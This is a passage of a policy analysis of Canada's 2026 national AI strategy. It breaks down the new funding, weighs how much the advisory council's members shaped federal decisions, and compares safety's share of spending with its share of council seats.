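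| Purpose | Programs | New money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Help with renting computing power ($700 million), Canadian Tech Growth Fund ($500 million), start-ups from the AI institutes ($130 million) | $1.33 billion | 56% |
| Adoption and skills | Regional AI Initiative ($500 million), health mission ($200 million), support for creators ($50 million), digital lessons for children ($30 million) | $780 million | 33% |
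| Infrastructure | Two health data projects ($100 million each) | $200 million | 8% |
| Safety | Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million | 2% |
| Research | No separate amount | | |

The $700 million helps companies pay for computing power and does not build data centres. For construction, the government relied on $2 billion it had announced earlier, as CFJC Today pointed out. The $700 million could also count as infrastructure, which would raise infrastructure's share to 38% and cut the companies' share to 27%.

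The research figure is also unclear. In his launch speech, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Carney promised nearly $350 million for the AI institutes, research and recruitment. If that includes the $130 million for start-ups, about $220 million remains, and it may not be part of the $2.36 billion.

iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) gives larger totals of $2.86 billion in new money and $6.6 billion overall. The extra $500 million of new money matches a Business Development Bank program called LIFT, which helps smaller companies finance AI tools. Adding $2 billion for computing and $1.75 billion for venture capital from earlier budgets brings the total to $6.61 billion.

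More than half of the new money is for AI companies, and Carney later gave investors more seats than they had on the older advisory bodies. This fits the reading that the membership signals policy. If one caused the other, the plan to finance companies led to the seats, because the plan came first.

Two council members had an earlier chance to influence the strategy, through the AI Strategy Task Force. Ajay Agrawal proposed moonshots there, and the government's new AI Missions Program resembles them. The program will bring companies, hospitals and governments together to pursue measurable goals, starting with health care. Agrawal may have helped persuade the government, although large public missions are a common idea in innovation policy.

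The government also left out some of the task force's advice. According to *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026), members had asked for tax breaks for companies that adopt AI and for fewer regulatory barriers to data centres. The strategy includes neither, and it does not seem to include Patrick Pichette's plan to make pension funds invest in technology. So even task force members who later joined the council had mixed success.

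### From 12% to 60% by 2034

The government's main target is for AI adoption. Statistics Canada found that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. About 14.5% planned to do so by mid-2026, so most of the increase needed to meet the target is still to come.

The government could get much closer to its target by changing the survey question. It promised that 60% of businesses will have "adopted AI tools", which is looser than using AI to produce something. ISED puts adoption among small and medium-sized businesses at about 8%, but Hemmadi and Osman cite a Business Development Bank report in which 30% of them use generative AI tools, such as chatbots.

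The subsidies can reach only a small part of the economy. The Regional AI Initiative offers between $125,000 and $5 million per project, mostly as loan-like funding. The new $500 million would pay for at most 4,000 projects, even if each received the minimum. Canada has more than a million businesses with employees, so an increase of 48 percentage points means roughly half a million new users.

Most of these businesses will have to adopt AI without this program, because the tools become cheaper or their competitors start using AI. Adoption is therefore a poor test of the council's influence. The adoption rate could reach 60% even if Carney ignored Eric Lamarre's advice, or stay at 30% even if he followed it.

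### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Justin Trudeau's government announced the institute in April 2024, along with $2 billion for computing power, after similar moves in Britain and the United States (The Logic, 2024). The institute opened that November with $50 million over five years. AI for All promises it another $50 million to track new risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models.

If the new money is also spread over five years, the institute will have about $20 million a year while the two commitments overlap. That would pay for roughly 100 researchers at $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing power or outside grants.

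The institute advises and investigates but does not regulate. In February 2026, a teenager who had exchanged disturbing messages with ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had not alerted the police about the messages. After this came out, AI minister Evan Solomon asked the institute to examine OpenAI's safety procedures. The institute could report its findings, but only the company or a new law could change those procedures.

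Solomon has also cited the institute's abilities as a reason to be confident that Canadian institutions could withstand Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at cyberattacks. That is a lot to expect from an organisation of this size. Bengio already chairs the group that helps the institute choose its research priorities, so any change in its work would be weak evidence that his council seat mattered.

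### The state of AI law in late 2026

Canada has no general law on AI safety. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines for offenders, but the government left many important details to later regulations. The bill died when Trudeau ended the parliamentary session in January 2025.

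Carney's government has focused on privacy and online harms. In AI for All, it promised rules to make chatbots safer and protection against surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to decide what to charge each customer. Research Money's *The Short Report* (2026) noted in June that Ottawa was moving to ban social media accounts for children.

By November there were two bills, one on privacy and one on online harms. Osborne (2026) reports in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?* that the government has set aside $176.3 million over five years for a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission to enforce both. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. A separate bill, the Protecting Victims Act of December 2025, would ban distributing sexual deepfakes made without consent.

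These measures could prevent serious harm to individuals, including children who confide in chatbots. They do much less about the dangers Bengio emphasises, such as AI agents that escape human control. No public federal bill appears to require licensing, registration or testing of the most advanced models. In the strategy, the government promised only to work with frontier companies and other countries to protect Canadians from cyberattacks and threats to national security.

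In November, Solomon expressed concern about the "frontier of AI" and said, "Our number one priority is Canadian safety" (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*). The rest of his sentence was about children, privacy and data, the subjects of the existing bills.

The government does have a plan for frontier AI abroad, but it is also older than the council. On 22 September, BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported that Solomon had discussed the organisation with his counterparts. Carney had raised the subject with other leaders before that, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). Bengio, who wants an international regulator, may well have helped to inspire the organisation. But his seat on the council cannot explain why the talks began, even though the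 organisation will look like a success for him if it opens in 2027.

### Decisions since 2 October

To credit a federal decision to a council member, we would want to see that the member had argued for it, that the government had not already planned it, and that there was time to change course. A minister or a published document confirming the link would be better still. The main decisions since the launch do not meet this standard:

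| Decision | Where it came from | Closest member |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1.6 billion for Cohere, October | Talks that began before September | Pichette recommended federal support for Cohere in 2025 |
| $500 million for AI, 15 October | Probably one of the programs in AI for All | None known |
| Tax breaks for founders and investors, 5 November | A promise in AI for All to study incentives by the 2026 budget | Jacobs and Agrawal could gain |
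| $1 billion for digital projects in government, 5 November | Plans in the 2025 budget and in AI for All | Pichette runs the agency responsible |
| Access to 500 megawatts of computing power, 5 November | Plans for large data centres in AI for All, with new financial tools | Fidler and Jacobs could gain |
| Digital safety commission, 5 November | Promises of privacy and online safety laws in AI for All | None known |

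MobileSyrup's *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding* (2026) is the source of the $500 million figure. AI for All promised the same amount for each of two programs, the Regional AI Initiative and the Canadian Tech Growth Fund. Ottawa often announces the same money more than once. For example, the 2025 budget included nearly $926 million for AI infrastructure, but $800 million of that came from an earlier strategy, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI and Buy Canadian strategies likely to launch in 2026*.

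The four November decisions were part of the federal budget, which the finance minister presented 34 days after Carney named the council. Officials normally settle most of a budget well before budget day, and there is no report that the council had met by that day.

We could easily give members too much credit for policies such as the tax breaks for founders and investors. *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that founders will pay no tax on up to $15 million of their gains from selling a business. Investors who put their profits from one Canadian company into another will, in some cases, be able to delay the tax for up to five years. The government expects to lose $715 million in revenue over five years.

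Jacobs and Agrawal could benefit as investors, but Ottawa had many reasons to act before it appointed either man. Build Canada and some task force members had already asked for similar measures, and the Conservatives had campaigned on one in 2025.

The same budget included a plan to merge the Business Development Bank of Canada with Export Development Canada. Both have invested in the fund Agrawal co-founded, so the merger could affect his business, but nothing suggests he asked for it.

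Pichette is the closest to an exception, because of his other job. Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, describes the money as meant for AI in departments and services. As head of the agency, Pichette can influence how the government spends it and might have helped to secure it, but he would have had that power without a seat on the council.

#### The 500 megawatts

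The plan for computing power is the policy most likely to reflect new advice. In AI for All, Ottawa planned to use demand from government and large industries to help finance data centres. The budget extends this approach to smaller AI companies through offtake agreements (promises to buy computing power in advance) and backstops (promises to pay if other customers don't).

Suppose 20 start-ups agree to rent part of a new data centre for a total of $50 million a year. The bank hesitates to lend to the developer because start-ups often fail, so Ottawa promises to cover any unpaid rent. If a fifth of the rent goes unpaid and the developer can't find new tenants, Ottawa owes $10 million that year.

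New tenants would be easy to find now. In *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026), Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab said that almost nobody has capacity available "at any price". But if demand for AI collapsed, many start-ups would fail at once and nobody would replace them, so the guarantee could cost almost nothing for years and then become very expensive.

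Sanja Fidler, John Graham or Louis Vachon could have suggested this design, since each knows part of how such projects are funded. But officials did not need the council to think of it, because Ottawa had already used similar tools for mining and carbon capture projects.

The details are still open, so the members have a real chance to influence them. Osborne points out that the budget does not clearly define "sovereign" computing power. If the government adopts a definition that favours Michelle Zatlyn's company or Bell, the members' advice might be the reason, but outsiders would struggle to prove it because each company can also lobby for the definition it prefers.

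If the government created a national registry of large AI models, that would be stronger evidence that the membership predicts policy. Gillian Hadfield has been proposing one since 2023, and it is not in the government's strategy, AI for All. Mandatory incident reporting would be weaker evidence, because the government already mentioned monitoring and reporting AI incidents in the strategy.

### Borrowed reputations

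The government has good reasons to want respected names on the council. ISED's AI for All cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems, and reports that half of Canadians consider AI a threat to humanity. The government can more easily defend a plan to spread AI to most businesses if a famous critic of the industry advises on it.

Carney mentioned Bengio in his June speech as one of the Canadian researchers behind modern AI, and the strategy presents LawZero and Cohere together as proof that Canada is at the frontier. Ottawa was therefore using Bengio's reputation before it gave him a seat. If this reading is right, ministers should also be citing the council to defend particular decisions, but they do not seem to have done so since October.

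Members who lend the government their reputation can also gain influence over it. Bengio could resign and explain why, which would embarrass the government far more than if it had never appointed him, so Carney has a reason to make some concession to him to prevent that. The threat works only if Bengio is willing to leave, and it is much weaker for members who are less well known or who want federal money.

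### Two seats out of 13 and 2% of the money

Specialists in AI safety and governance hold 15% of the council's seats, but safety receives only 2% of the new money in AI for All. The comparison depends on which spending we count, so the table below adds later commitments one at a time. We assume that Canada pays half of the maximum $300 million for LawZero, and we count the whole digital safety commission as safety spending, although part of the commission's work will be about privacy.

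| What is included | Safety | Total | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money in AI for All | $50 million | $2.36 billion | 2% |
| Plus LawZero | $200 million | $2.51 billion | 8% |
| Plus the digital safety commission | $376 million | $2.69 billion | 14% |
| Plus $1 billion for digital projects in government | $376 million | $3.69 billion | 10% |
| Plus the investment in Cohere | $376 million | $5.29 billion | 7% |

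A supporter of the government could cite only the third row, where safety's share of the money almost equals its share of the seats, and a critic could cite only the first.

In 2024, Trudeau's government gave the safety institute $50 million of a $2.4 billion AI package, which is also 2%. Safety's share of the main AI package was the same under two prime ministers who had appointed different advisers, which suggests that habit or cost has mattered more than who gives the advice.

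The shares also need not be equal. Chips and data centres are expensive, while safety research mostly requires people. A law can do a lot with little public money because companies pay most of the cost of obeying it. If Parliament required safety tests for advanced models, the government would need inspectors, but safety's share of federal AI spending might barely change.

Council seats can't be valued in money the same way. A town building a school might have one fire engineer among seven advisers and spend 2% of the budget on alarms and sprinklers without seeming to neglect fire safety. People would worry if the architects ignored the engineer's advice about the exits.

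For Bengio and Hadfield, the equivalent question is whether they can change the conditions on money meant for other purposes. Ottawa could, for example, let a company use the 500 megawatts to train a powerful model only if the safety institute can test the model before release. This condition would add little to the budget and might do more for safety than another $50 million.
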